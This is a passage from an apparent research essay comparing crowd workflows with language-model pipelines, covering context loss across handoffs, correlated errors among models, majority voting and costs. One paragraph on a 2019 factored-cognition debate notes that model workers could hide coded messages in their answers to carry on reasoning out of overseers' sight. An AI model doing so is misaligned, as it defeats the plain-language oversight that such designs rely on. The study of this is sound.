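Adding GPT-4's labels to those from the advanced interface raised accuracy to 87.5% with one algorithm and 87.0% with another. The first removed almost a quarter of GPT-4's errors. The crowd was better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at the other four categories, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. But only two of the eight algorithms produced this gain, and someone starting a new project wouldn't know which to use.

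For anyone designing a pipeline, the combined result is more informative than the head-to-head comparison, because it suggests that a less accurate worker can still be worth including if it makes different mistakes. But the result covers only one small step, with no subtasks that depend on each other. *Power-up! What Can Generative Models Do for Human Computation Workflows?* (2023) describes a model as a cog in a larger workflow and points out that studies had measured models on individual tasks, which left open how they change the workflow as a whole.

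Comparisons from this period are further complicated because some crowd workers may have used language models. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined summaries of medical abstracts that Mechanical Turk workers had submitted, and concluded that machines already produced much of the text that researchers collect from crowds. The study by He and colleagues collected its labels a few months later, in August and September 2023. Its workers chose labels instead of writing, and their strengths differed from GPT-4's, so most of them were probably not submitting a model's answers. For written work, the most reliable human baselines are from before 2022, such as the original Soylent edits.

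Published reruns of these workflows with 2025 or 2026 models are hard to find. *On replacing humans with human simulators* (2025) compares a workflow powered by people with one powered by a model. Both versions had conversations that cut off early and speech recognition errors, presumably because these problems arise in the connection between the user and the worker. Replacing the people with a model still required changes, since each can have difficulties that the other rarely has.

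A second study from that year gives a reason to keep people in some steps. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) is about systems that answer questions using documents found by a search. It used 903 answers written by people and 903 by models, and had both people and models judge which of two answers was more useful in various respects. The human judgments were reliable and cost-effective compared with the models' judgments. A pipeline could therefore have models write the answers and people choose between them, although the result may differ for newer models.

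### The kinds of prediction these studies can test

These studies mainly test the claim that workflows that succeed with crowds also succeed with models. The rebuilt workflows had all worked with crowds, and models could carry out every one, usually after some redesign. This reasonably supports the weaker form of the claim, that a model can do the steps a person did.

Showing that dividing the work is as useful with models as it was with people is harder. Without the crowd, there would have been no table of cars, because nobody would make one alone. A model will attempt the whole job when asked, and in the three case studies it finished in under half a minute. A workflow is therefore worth using with a model only if it produces something better, such as a complete list or a more original story. It did so in some cases, but in the students' assignment it won ten times out of 19, which is little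 reason to assume that it will.

The claim that crowd failures carry over to models remains almost untested, because researchers chose workflows that had succeeded with crowds. Soylent's workers missed some errors because they didn't know what a GUI was, and a model is unlikely to share that gap in knowledge. But the abrupt transitions in the shortened texts recurred with different workers, which suggests that the workflow caused them. A direct test would repeat a few dozen documented crowd failures with models, using the same workflows, to see how many come from gaps in workers' knowledge and how many from the workflow.

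The studies also don't establish whether designs rank the same way with models as with crowds, which is what someone choosing between two designs most needs to know. Testing this requires trying at least two ways of dividing the same task with both crowds and models. Mechanical Novel had beaten a plan of successive revisions when crowds did the work, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the model version only with single prompts. They also describe a finding that when crowd workers improved on one another's ideas in turn, the average idea was better than when they worked separately, but the best idea was worse. This would be easy to check with models. The students' models showed a similar tendency to converge, and a short instruction reduced it, so the ranking might hold for one prompt and reverse for another.

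## Whether model workers lose context as people did

Workers lose context throughout the evidence from people, but in three different ways. A relay player could spend the whole ten minutes reading and have no time left to work. A player with plenty of time could receive notes that omitted the one fact that mattered. A player could also look at the right line of code without seeing what was wrong with it, which may be why one faulty flag went uncorrected for 41 turns. Models mostly don't run short of reading time. They do have the same problem with incomplete notes, and they fail to use what they have read in some ways that people don't.

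### Time to read

As in the relay, a turn of T minutes with r minutes of reading leaves T − r minutes for useful work. If a job needs 60 useful minutes and the notes take eight minutes to read, a ten-minute turn leaves only two useful minutes, so the job takes 30 turns, or 300 minutes. A 30-minute turn leaves 22 useful minutes, so the job takes three turns, or at most 90 minutes. Only the turn length differs between the two cases, so a group that seems unable to share a job may just have turns that are too short.

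Models read far faster than people. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) asked GPT-5 questions about 131,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). Each question cost 14 cents on average. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than six hours to read that much text.

Handoffs still cost money because developers pay for the tokens each call takes in. Suppose a job needs 60,000 tokens of new text and each call first reads everything written so far. Thirty calls that write 2,000 tokens each will read 870,000 tokens in total, while three calls that write 20,000 each will read 60,000. At roughly the price in that test, the reading costs about 90 cents for the thirty calls and six cents for the three. Longer turns are cheaper for models too, but the extra cost of short ones is small enough that many developers could ignore it.

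A firmer limit is the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. GPT-5's window held 272,000 tokens. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model 1,000 documents totalling six to eleven million tokens, it could not answer without some way of dividing them. Models therefore face the relay's reading problem only with very large inputs, and the relay's failures from that problem are a poor guide to how a pipeline with ten pages of notes would perform.

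### What the notes leave out

Reading quickly doesn't help a model if the notes leave out a fact it needs. The best-known argument for this comes from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent named Devin. An agent is a model that works through a job over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines asking agents to copy the video game Flappy Bird. One agent builds the background and another builds the bird. The first misunderstands and produces scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. A third agent then has to combine them.

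Showing both agents the original request might prevent the misunderstanding, but they could still choose different visual styles, since neither sees what the other is doing. Yan's principle is that actions carry unstated decisions, and that these can conflict. He recommended that agents share the full record of their work, and that by default a single agent do the whole job in sequence. Conflicting unstated decisions also caused the mismatched cuts in Soylent's technical passage.

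The game is an illustration, but Yan also describes a handoff that developers tried and largely abandoned. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model explain a change in words and a small model rewrite the file to match. The small model often misread the explanation when it was slightly ambiguous. By mid-2025, it was more common for a single model to do both steps.

For jobs too long for one agent's context window, he suggested using a separate model to compress the history into its key details and decisions. He warned that this is hard to get right, as it is for whoever summarises page 12 of the bus-lane report.

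Ten months later, Yan partly revised his view in *Multi-Agents* (2026). Cognition had found working arrangements in which several agents contribute advice or checks but only one writes. He credits better models, which had become good at condensing context for a collaborator. People still made little real use of arrangements where many agents write in parallel.

The remaining difficulties resemble those people have when they work together. Manager agents gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well, and assumed their helpers could see what the managers had seen. Helpers did not report discoveries their colleagues needed unless engineers had arranged for it. When a weaker model consulted a stronger one, choosing what to pass on was so hard that Cognition settled for copying the weaker model's entire context. That works, but factored cognition depends on subquestions that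 can be answered without the entire context.

Yan expects training to close these gaps, since models had never practised on tasks that required them to brief one another. He may be right, and he reports one company's experience without controlled comparisons. But the models left out important information even though they had no careers or fees at stake, which supports Wentworth's claim that coordination fails even among workers who mean well.

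### Keeping the source within reach

A pipeline can avoid some omissions by letting workers go back to the original text. Recursive language models do this. The method goes as follows:

1. A program stores the whole input as a variable in a coding environment. The main model sees only its length, its opening and instructions for accessing it.
2. The main model writes code to search the input, cut out passages and send them to further model calls with questions. A loop can send thousands of passages this way.
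3. The program keeps the replies in other variables and shows the main model only a short extract of anything the code prints.
4. The main model writes more code in the light of what it has seen, until it sets a final answer.

Ought's Mosaic had pointers to long material for much the same reason. With a pointer, unlike a summary, nobody has to decide in advance what will matter. A model that reaches the table on page 80 can search for the definition of "commuting time".

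Zhang and colleagues compared this method with GPT-5 alone and with an agent that summarised what it had read whenever its window filled up. Two of the tasks had inputs that could exceed the window. In one, the model had to answer questions about collections of computer code, and in the other it needed facts from several of the 1,000 documents. The inputs for the other two tasks fit easily. In the counting task, the model had to classify nearly every line of a text and add up the results. In the pairs task, it had to find all pairs of entries that met some condition.

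| Method with GPT-5 | Code | Documents | Counting | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarise when full | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Stored input, no further calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Stored input, one level of further calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

Scores are out of 100. The documents column is the best test of what summaries lose. Keeping the source available raised the score from 70.5 to 88.0, even without further calls. Part of that gap may be due to the summariser, because the summaries were written by GPT-5-nano, a much cheaper model, to save money. With another model, Qwen3-Coder, the gap was smaller, with scores of 38.0 from summaries and 46.0 with the source available. On the code questions, summaries did as well as the stored input without further calls. Summaries therefore lowered scores a lot on some tasks and little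 on others, much as one would expect from the crowd that rated film scenes nearly as well from summaries as from the whole film.

In the last two columns, GPT-5 had all the text in its context but still failed to do all the comparisons, and it found almost none of the pairs. The summarising agent did equally badly, probably because the input never filled its window and it had little to summarise. Splitting the text among many calls raised the score to 58.0, and allowing three levels of calls raised it to 76.0.

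More levels did not always help. Qwen3-Coder's score on the counting task fell from 48.0 with one level to 26.0 with two, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to errors in the model's code that spread to lower-level calls. The average cost was similar to that of other methods, but a few runs became expensive when the model had difficulty finding an answer.

### Reading everything and still getting it wrong

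A person who has read two pages carefully can usually answer a simple question about them, even with other documents at hand, but models are less dependable. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested models on problems they could solve, with the facts at the start of the input, the question at the end and irrelevant essays in between. With 30,000 tokens of input, a small Llama model could still recite the facts word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. Accuracy still fell when blank space replaced the essays.

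The size of the loss varied widely across tasks and models, all of which are now old. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost seven percentage points on school mathematics and none on adding three numbers, Gemini improved by six points on the mathematics, and Claude 3.5 lost 68 points on the multiple-choice questions.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes that length itself is to blame. In 126,473 trials, five small open models had to look up a value in a text. Four of the five stayed at least 97% accurate when the text was padded with neutral filler. Adding a single sentence that gave a rival value for the same item made the losses 9 to 110 times as large. The two results are partly compatible, since Du and colleagues also found that models could still locate the facts and lost accuracy mainly when they had to reason with them. But the newer result matters more for handoffs,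 because shared notes can contain rival values. Documents full of abandoned attempts, like those some relay players inherited, contain many of them. A pipeline's notes on the bus-lane report would also contain them if two workers had recorded different definitions of commuting time.

Larger and more recent models also lose accuracy as documents get longer, though by very different amounts. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy at the longer length, while one model lost none. Most models also became more likely to invent answers about things that weren't in the documents.

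In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models one overall score for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and another for inputs of up to a million. The second score was 24.3% lower on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5%, while the worst model lost 60.5%. Some of the loss arose because the test cut out the middle of any input too long for a model's context window, so the model never saw that text. The loss also depended on the task. GPT-5.2 remained nearly perfect at learning from examples in its input, but its question-answering score fell from 75 to 31.

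A task's difficulty seems to affect models' performance more than the length of the text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that several leading models, including GPT 5.4 and Opus 4.6, did well on inputs of about 128,000 tokens, but performance collapsed for all of them when the questions became harder.

The most relevant recent test for divided work is by Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, because it separates finding a fact from keeping track of changes, and a worker who takes over a half-finished job needs to do both. In one task, balls sit under cups, and the model reads a long list of swaps, then reports where the balls ended up. In another, it reads the starting version of some code and a series of edits, then writes out a few lines of the edited code. No single sentence contains the answer, and missing one change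 can make the answer wrong.

At 512,000 tokens, five leading commercial models, including GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were close to perfect at finding facts, but were often no better than simple guessing strategies on the tasks with cups, piles of coins and a simulated market. Across the wider set of 30 models, performance on some tasks fell by up to 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

Some models in the cup task worked through the swaps one at a time until they reached their output limit, much like a relay player running out of their ten minutes. Raising the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes improved results, but raising it to 32,000 brought no further gain. Yen and colleagues also told the models not to rely on code, which would solve the cup task easily. A pipeline could use code for that task, but it would have no such shortcut for tracking how an argument changed over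 a hundred pages of notes.

How much context a language model loses depends on its design and varies with its price. *MSA* (2026) describes a design that selects which parts of a huge memory to attend to, and reports that its question-answering score fell by only 8.8% between 16,000 and 100 million tokens, though the developers measured this themselves on one kind of task. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that on a test of recall from long text, the budget model Luna scored 41.3% and the flagship Sol scored 91.5%. A pipeline built from the cheapest models will therefore lose more context than results for leading models suggest.

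### Mistakes already in the context

Models also have a weakness that nobody reported in the relay. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list that paired common words with numbers. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the list, and almost all the models got the first step right. But the best of the smaller models, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns.

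Some decline is expected even if accuracy per step stays constant, because each added step is another chance to make an error. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets through t steps without error with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without error, and at 99.9%, about 693. But the models also got worse at individual steps as they went on.

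To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. When none were wrong, very large models were almost perfect at turn 100. As the share of wrong answers rose, the models' accuracy on the next step fell, even though the step was no harder. This is probably because training teaches models to continue a text in the same vein, so they tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues contrast this with people, who usually get better at a task with practice.

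Larger models still had this problem, but Qwen3 models trained to reason before each answer did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the history also helped models without that training. Most leading models now reason before answering, so this weakness may matter less than it did.

This doesn't show that such a model would repair the errors it inherits, because the measure counts a step as correct if the model adds the new number properly, whatever total it started from. A worker could do its own step correctly and still pass on a wrong total, just as a relay player could write good code around the faulty flag. The experiment also presented the errors as the model's own past answers, and a worker in a pipeline might treat another worker's notes differently. The task was much simpler than most real jobs, although Sinha and colleagues report the same effect in some more realistic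 tests of agents.

### When a short, clean context is better

A short context helps when someone can tell which facts a step needs and copy them exactly. Du and colleagues had GPT-4o recite the relevant evidence and then answer from a new, shorter prompt, which improved its results by up to 4% on a test where it already did well. The gain should be larger when the full record contains competing claims or earlier mistakes, because the short version can leave them out. In code review, Yan likewise found that a reviewer that had seen none of the earlier work did best.

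Jobs made up of many small decisions also suit short calls. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) describes a pipeline that collects evidence about which healthcare organisations use which software. A call wrongly spliced together 6 in 100 of its supporting quotations when it had to report a single relationship, and 15 in 100 when it had to report four to seven. Pages with more relationships may also be harder, which could explain some of the difference. The pipeline gives each call one narrow task, and ordinary code checks that every quotation appears on the page. With GPT-5, the recursive method consistently beat the plain model on inputs above about 16,000 tokens, which also supports using short calls.

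A long context is better when nobody can tell beforehand what will matter, or when one step makes choices that other steps must match. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time from a short context that contains everything it needs, and 75% of the time from the whole document. If it always fails when something is missing, the short context is better only if it is complete more than 83% of the time. Preparing a complete context may be easy for a question about one table and much harder for the headline claim about the bus lanes.

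### A model that could think for 1,000 days

In 2019, someone in an online discussion of factored cognition asked why one would divide a long task into pieces if a model could give the answer an average person would reach after thinking for any length of time. An operator could set that time to ten minutes or to 1,000 days.

The time spent on handoffs alone favours leaving a task whole. A thousand days contain 144,000 ten-minute turns. If workers spent the first eight minutes of each turn reading, the same useful work would take 720,000 turns, or 5,000 days.

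One reply was that the ten-minute limit mainly saves money on training examples, and that safety comes from each worker only answering its question and writing every message in plain language. A time limit can't guarantee this, because workers could hide coded messages in their answers and carry on one long train of thought between them.

The same person doubted that a model trained on ten minutes of thinking would extend to 1,000 days. Long human thinking may involve states of mind that never occur in the first ten minutes, and the model would have seen no examples of them. By contrast, a system that learns to multiply small numbers can go on to large ones because the steps are the same. The questioner answered that a model which simulated a brain could keep running the simulation. The questioner also expected most of a model's learning to come from existing text, some of which took its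 authors a year of thought.

That expectation describes today's models fairly well, except that, unlike the imagined model, they can't work indefinitely without getting worse. How long they last depends on the model. When Sinha and colleagues asked for many additions in a single turn, leading models that answered directly managed no more than six, while GPT-5, which reasons first, managed 2,176. The next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. For capability, it makes sense to split a job at the point where continuing in a longer context would start to hurt the work more than a handoff would. For a model that can read a book's worth of text for 14 cents, that point will often come long after a person's ten minutes, and it will move as models improve. A developer who keeps the pieces shorter than that needs another reason, such as wanting to read every message between workers.

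## What reliability costs when the workers share their errors

Reliability is another reason to keep the pieces short. When a piece has a short answer, several workers can do it and a program can keep the majority answer. Crowd workflows such as Find-Fix-Verify relied on this repetition, which made up most of their cost. Model calls cost so little that a pipeline can repeat each piece many more times. But a vote removes an error only if most workers avoid it, and copies of one model often make the same mistakes.

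### A chain of 100 steps

Suppose a job has 100 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. If errors at different steps are independent and no mistake is corrected later, a worker with accuracy p = 0.99 per step succeeds with probability p¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Now let three workers do every step and keep the majority answer. Write e for each worker's error rate, which is 1 − p. If the workers err independently, and any two wrong answers agree (the worst case for voting), the majority is wrong with probability

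3e²(1 − e) + e³.

For e = 0.01 this comes to 0.000298, or about one step in 3,400. The chain of 100 steps then succeeds about 97% of the time.

Suppose instead that all copies share half of each worker's errors. At 0.5% of steps, something about the step leads every copy to the same wrong answer. At the other 99.5%, the workers err independently at a rate u, which has to keep each worker's total error rate at 1%:

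0.005 + 0.995u = 0.01, so u ≈ 0.00503.

The majority of three is now wrong with probability

0.005 + 0.995 × [3u²(1 − u) + u³] ≈ 0.00508.

More votes shrink the part in square brackets towards zero but don't change the 0.005, so no number of votes can raise the chain's reliability above 0.995¹⁰⁰.

| Workers at each step | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 37% | 37% |
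| Three | 97% | 60.1% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 60.6% |

When workers share half of their errors, all the votes after the third add less than half a percentage point in total. To reach 97% by voting, the developer would need workers with an error rate of about 0.06%, roughly a sixteenth of the original.

The shared errors are also hard to spot. In this example, all three workers agree in about 98.5% of the cases where a vote of three gives the wrong answer. A supervisor who looked only at split votes would miss nearly all of these mistakes.

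### When more votes make things worse

The example assumes that every copy is wrong during a shared failure. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar model with nine workers, but some of them can be right during a shared failure. If each worker has a 40% chance of erring during such a failure, the majority of nine is wrong about 27% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, the majority is wrong about 73% of the time, so the group does worse than a single worker.

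For steps with two possible answers, *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of votes grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of steps that a single worker is more likely to get wrong than right. If there are no such steps, enough votes will remove every error, even when the workers' errors are correlated.

A tree can also lose information when it combines votes. Suppose nine independent workers each err 10% of the time. A supervisor who takes the majority of all nine votes is wrong about 0.09% of the time. If three team leaders each collect three votes and report only the majority, the supervisor is wrong about 0.23% of the time, because a two-to-one verdict looks the same as a unanimous one. The team leaders can avoid this loss by also reporting the vote count. In an HCH tree, where every level condenses the answers from below, workers would have to report how far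 their helpers agreed.

### How alike the samples of one model are

The simplest way to get several votes is to ask the same model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in how it writes the answer. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) measured how much this helps, using 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a program is correct or whether evidence supports a claim.

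Each judgement can be modelled as the sum of a part shared equally by all the workers and a part specific to one worker. The correlation ρ measures how large the shared part is. At ρ = 0 the workers err independently, and at ρ = 1 they always agree. Between samples of the same model, the median ρ was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84, and a majority vote of three samples did almost no better than one sample. Between models from different families, all with published parameters, ρ was about 0.6.

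If every worker is right with probability p and ρ lies between 0 and 1, an unlimited number of votes still leaves an error rate of

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Putting the measured correlations into this formula gives the best that voting could do for a chain of 100 steps, with workers who are each right 99% of the time.

| Correlation | Workers it describes | Chain succeeds, unlimited votes |
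|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent | 100% |
| 0.60 | Models from different families | 87% |
| 0.84 | Samples of one model (mean) | 57% |
| 1.00 | Samples of one model (median) | 37% |

So the assumption that copies share half of their errors is close to what the average for one model implies. But the table is only a rough guide, because some of Li and Hai's tasks were so hard that models did little better than guessing, and rare errors on easy steps may be more random.

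A similar gap appears in another kind of task, rough numerical estimation. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of two answers from the same small model had a correlation of 0.91 on one set of questions, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. On another set, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.37. Errors were less correlated between different models than within the same model on all four sets.

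Some errors persist across repeated samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if a model's default answer is wrong and 15 random samples all repeat it. Drawing more samples is unlikely to correct such an error.

Training models to reason before they answer has changed this picture in two opposite ways. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two sizes of the Qwen3 model, which lets users switch reasoning on or off without changing anything else. Each version answered every problem eight times. On 500 mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model were identical 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Reasoning raised this figure in all ten comparisons, across five tests and both sizes.

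But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the model's answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. On the 500 mathematics problems these effects roughly cancelled out, and taking eight votes instead of one removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning. On the other four tests, where the models made more mistakes, voting removed about 16% of the errors with reasoning and 9% without it. So a reasoning model leaves fewer errors to remove, but in these tests voting removed at least as large a share of them as it did without reasoning. Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to answers the model seemed confident about, on eight models and five tests, and none reliably beat a plain majority.

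### How alike different models are

A developer could instead use models from several companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. With 349 models and harder questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

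Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. One model from Google and one from another company, Writer, agreed on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them. A developer who replaces a mixed group of weak models with a mixed group of strong ones should expect fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors will probably be common to several models.

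Voting across models can therefore do worse than picking the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Shared errors may not fully explain why the vote did worse than the best model, because a simple majority also counts the weakest model's vote as much as the strongest's.

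In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) separated these causes by calculating how often the models' majority vote would be right if each model kept its own accuracy but made errors independently. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With independent errors, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

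A standard formula turns the average correlation c between workers' errors into a number of independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The formula approaches 1/c as n grows, so even an unlimited panel of such models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. Rewording the question and adding randomness made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered the nine models' equivalent from 2.2 votes to 1.9.

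*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried another remedy in a system for competition mathematics. It told copies of a model to use different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. The copies were expected to make different errors, but the idea failed.

Disagreement between models is still a useful warning. On the 319 items where all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, far more often than independent votes would be. But those items account for only about 29 of the panel's 280 errors. The other 250 or so had at least one dissenting vote, so a person who checked the split votes would have seen most of the mistakes. That is much better than in the example with three copies of one model, but the person would have had to check 681 of the 1,000 items.

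### Whether people err more independently

Human votes appear to be more independent than model votes. Kohli estimates that ten people provided the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, while nine models provided 2.2 to 2.5 on the same items. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, and cites a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for members of a human crowd.

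Neither comparison is quite fair to the models. Kohli defined the right answer as whatever most of 100 people chose, so a mistake that most people shared would have counted as correct. The human range for forecasting comes from other research, and on some questions everyone errs in the same direction. People also share gaps in knowledge, as Soylent's workers did with a technical term. The difference is large enough that some of it is probably real, but how much is uncertain.

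Shared errors make some crowd results less useful for predicting how models will perform. If a crowd workflow succeeded because ten people voted on each step, a pipeline that uses ten calls to one model instead loses most of the benefit of voting. The pipeline may still succeed if one call is much more accurate than one person.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used repeated calls to one small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to make over a million correct moves in a row. The measurements above, however, suggest that repeated calls to one model should be a poor way to make a long chain reliable.

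The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. A worker that erred once in 1,000 moves would make more than a thousand mistakes.

The system, which Meyerson and colleagues call MAKER, works as follows:

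1. **Splitting.** Each call makes one move. The model receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns its move and the new position. It sees nothing of the earlier history.
2. **Voting.** The program collects answers until one is ahead of every other by k votes. In the full run, k was 3.
3. **Discarding.** The program throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.

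If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong answer, it wins the vote with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999, a two-vote lead would give about a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without error, and a three-vote lead would give a 99.9% chance. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer chain needs few extra votes per step.

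Voting also changes the best size for a piece of work. Long turns reduce the overhead of handoffs, but votes on long answers rarely match, because a single different move makes two answers different. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, if a worker gets each move right 99% of the time, giving each call 1,000 moves would cost about 17,000 times as much as giving it one, for the same 95% chance of success. Short turns are therefore much cheaper when a job needs exact agreement and little context.

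Discarding long answers helped mainly by reducing shared errors. About one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter ones. In one long answer, the model missed that disk 1 was on top of disk 2, listed three legal moves instead of one, and repeated its reasoning until it ran out of space. Such answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they tended to recur on the same steps, so discarding them reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

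One step still needed 18 votes. The model sometimes misread which disk was on top of a peg and chose an illegal move. Two of the three competing answers made this same move but recorded the resulting position differently, so the program counted them as different answers. This split the wrong votes and made it easier for the right answer to win.

### Why that puzzle suits voting

Errors on the Tower of Hanoi seem to be mostly random slips. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, and it never failed the same move both times. At an error rate of one in 1,000, each run would have about ten errors, so if the runs had shared half of them, about five moves should have failed twice. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also found that models' failures on a version of the puzzle with randomly relabelled disks fit a gradual build-up of small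 random errors better than a breakdown in reasoning.

The puzzle has other convenient features. The prompt contains a complete strategy, so no worker has to plan. The next worker needs only the current position and the last move, so a handoff loses nothing. Every step has one right answer in a fixed notation, so a program can count votes without interpreting them. Moves are about equally hard, and the error rate did not rise as Meyerson and colleagues added disks. They acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test reliable execution.

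The bus-lane report has none of these features. Two careful workers would describe the same finding in different words, and someone would have to judge whether they agreed. If whoever prepared the notes left out the definition on page 12, every worker who received those notes would misread the table on page 80 in the same way. This error comes from the workflow, so voting would not correct it even if the workers were people.

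The method can fail even on a similar puzzle. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried one-move calls on Checkers Jumping, where the player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping. They again supplied the best strategy and required a lead of three votes. With 11 pieces a side, which takes 143 moves, the model o4-mini finished the puzzle in 14% of runs without voting and 76% with it. With 12 pieces a side, which takes 168 moves, it finished in 0% of runs without voting and 16% with it.

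Most moves were easy, but o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time. If the right answer has a 40% chance and there is one wrong alternative, voting until one answer leads by three selects the right answer only 23% of the time. A worker's average accuracy can therefore be misleading. A model that is always right on 99 steps out of 100 and always wrong on the other one has an average accuracy of 99%, but it will never finish the chain, however many times it votes.

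Pushkin and Abbé fixed many of these failures by making the subtasks longer. When several one-move answers disagreed, their program had the model plan eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, then counted the choices for the current move in those plans. This raised o4-mini's success with 12 pieces a side from 16% to 56%. Looking further ahead probably helped because a wrong move can lead to an obvious contradiction later. The program still accepts a move immediately if all the one-move answers agree, so it doesn't catch unanimous mistakes.

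The hard moves also differed a good deal between models. On this task, unlike Kohli's, using different models together might remove many of the errors that repeated calls to one model can't, but Pushkin and Abbé did not test this.

### The price of another opinion

The cost of an extra vote depends on who casts it. Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, recommends paying them at least $12 an hour and requires at least $8. It usually charges companies a fee of 42.8% on top of that pay. A one-minute judgement therefore costs a company about 29 cents at the recommended rate and 19 cents at the minimum.

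Meyerson and colleagues list model prices from October 2025. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, cost 5 cents per million tokens read and 20 cents per million written. Kimi-K2, a much larger one, cost $1 and $3. A judgement that requires reading 500 tokens, enough for a short passage and instructions, and writing 300 would cost less than a hundredth of a cent with GPT-OSS-20B and about a seventh of a cent with Kimi-K2. The money for one human judgement at the recommended rate would cover about 3,400 of these calls to the small model or 200 to the large one.

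A model that reasons at length saves less money. At Kimi-K2's price, one human judgement would cost only as much as about 18 calls to a model that wrote 5,000 tokens before answering. Prices have changed since 2025, but a short model call would have to become many times more expensive to cost as much as a minute of a person's work.

At these rates, three human votes on each of 100 steps would cost about $86, and three short calls to Kimi-K2 on each would cost 42 cents. For the million-move puzzle, three one-minute human votes per move would cost about $900,000. Crowd researchers could not have afforded this much repetition, so the high cost of checking in their experiments is a poor guide to the cost of the same plan with models.

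Model votes are cheaper than human votes, but adding more of them helps only up to a point. Using Kohli's estimates, ten human votes cost $2.86 and are worth four to six independent votes, so each independent vote costs between 49 and 71 cents. Nine short calls at Kimi-K2's price cost about 1.3 cents and are worth just over two independent votes, or roughly half a cent each. But on Kohli's main test, no number of similar models would be worth three independent votes. The same formula suggests that an unlimited group of people would be worth between 6 and 12 independent votes.

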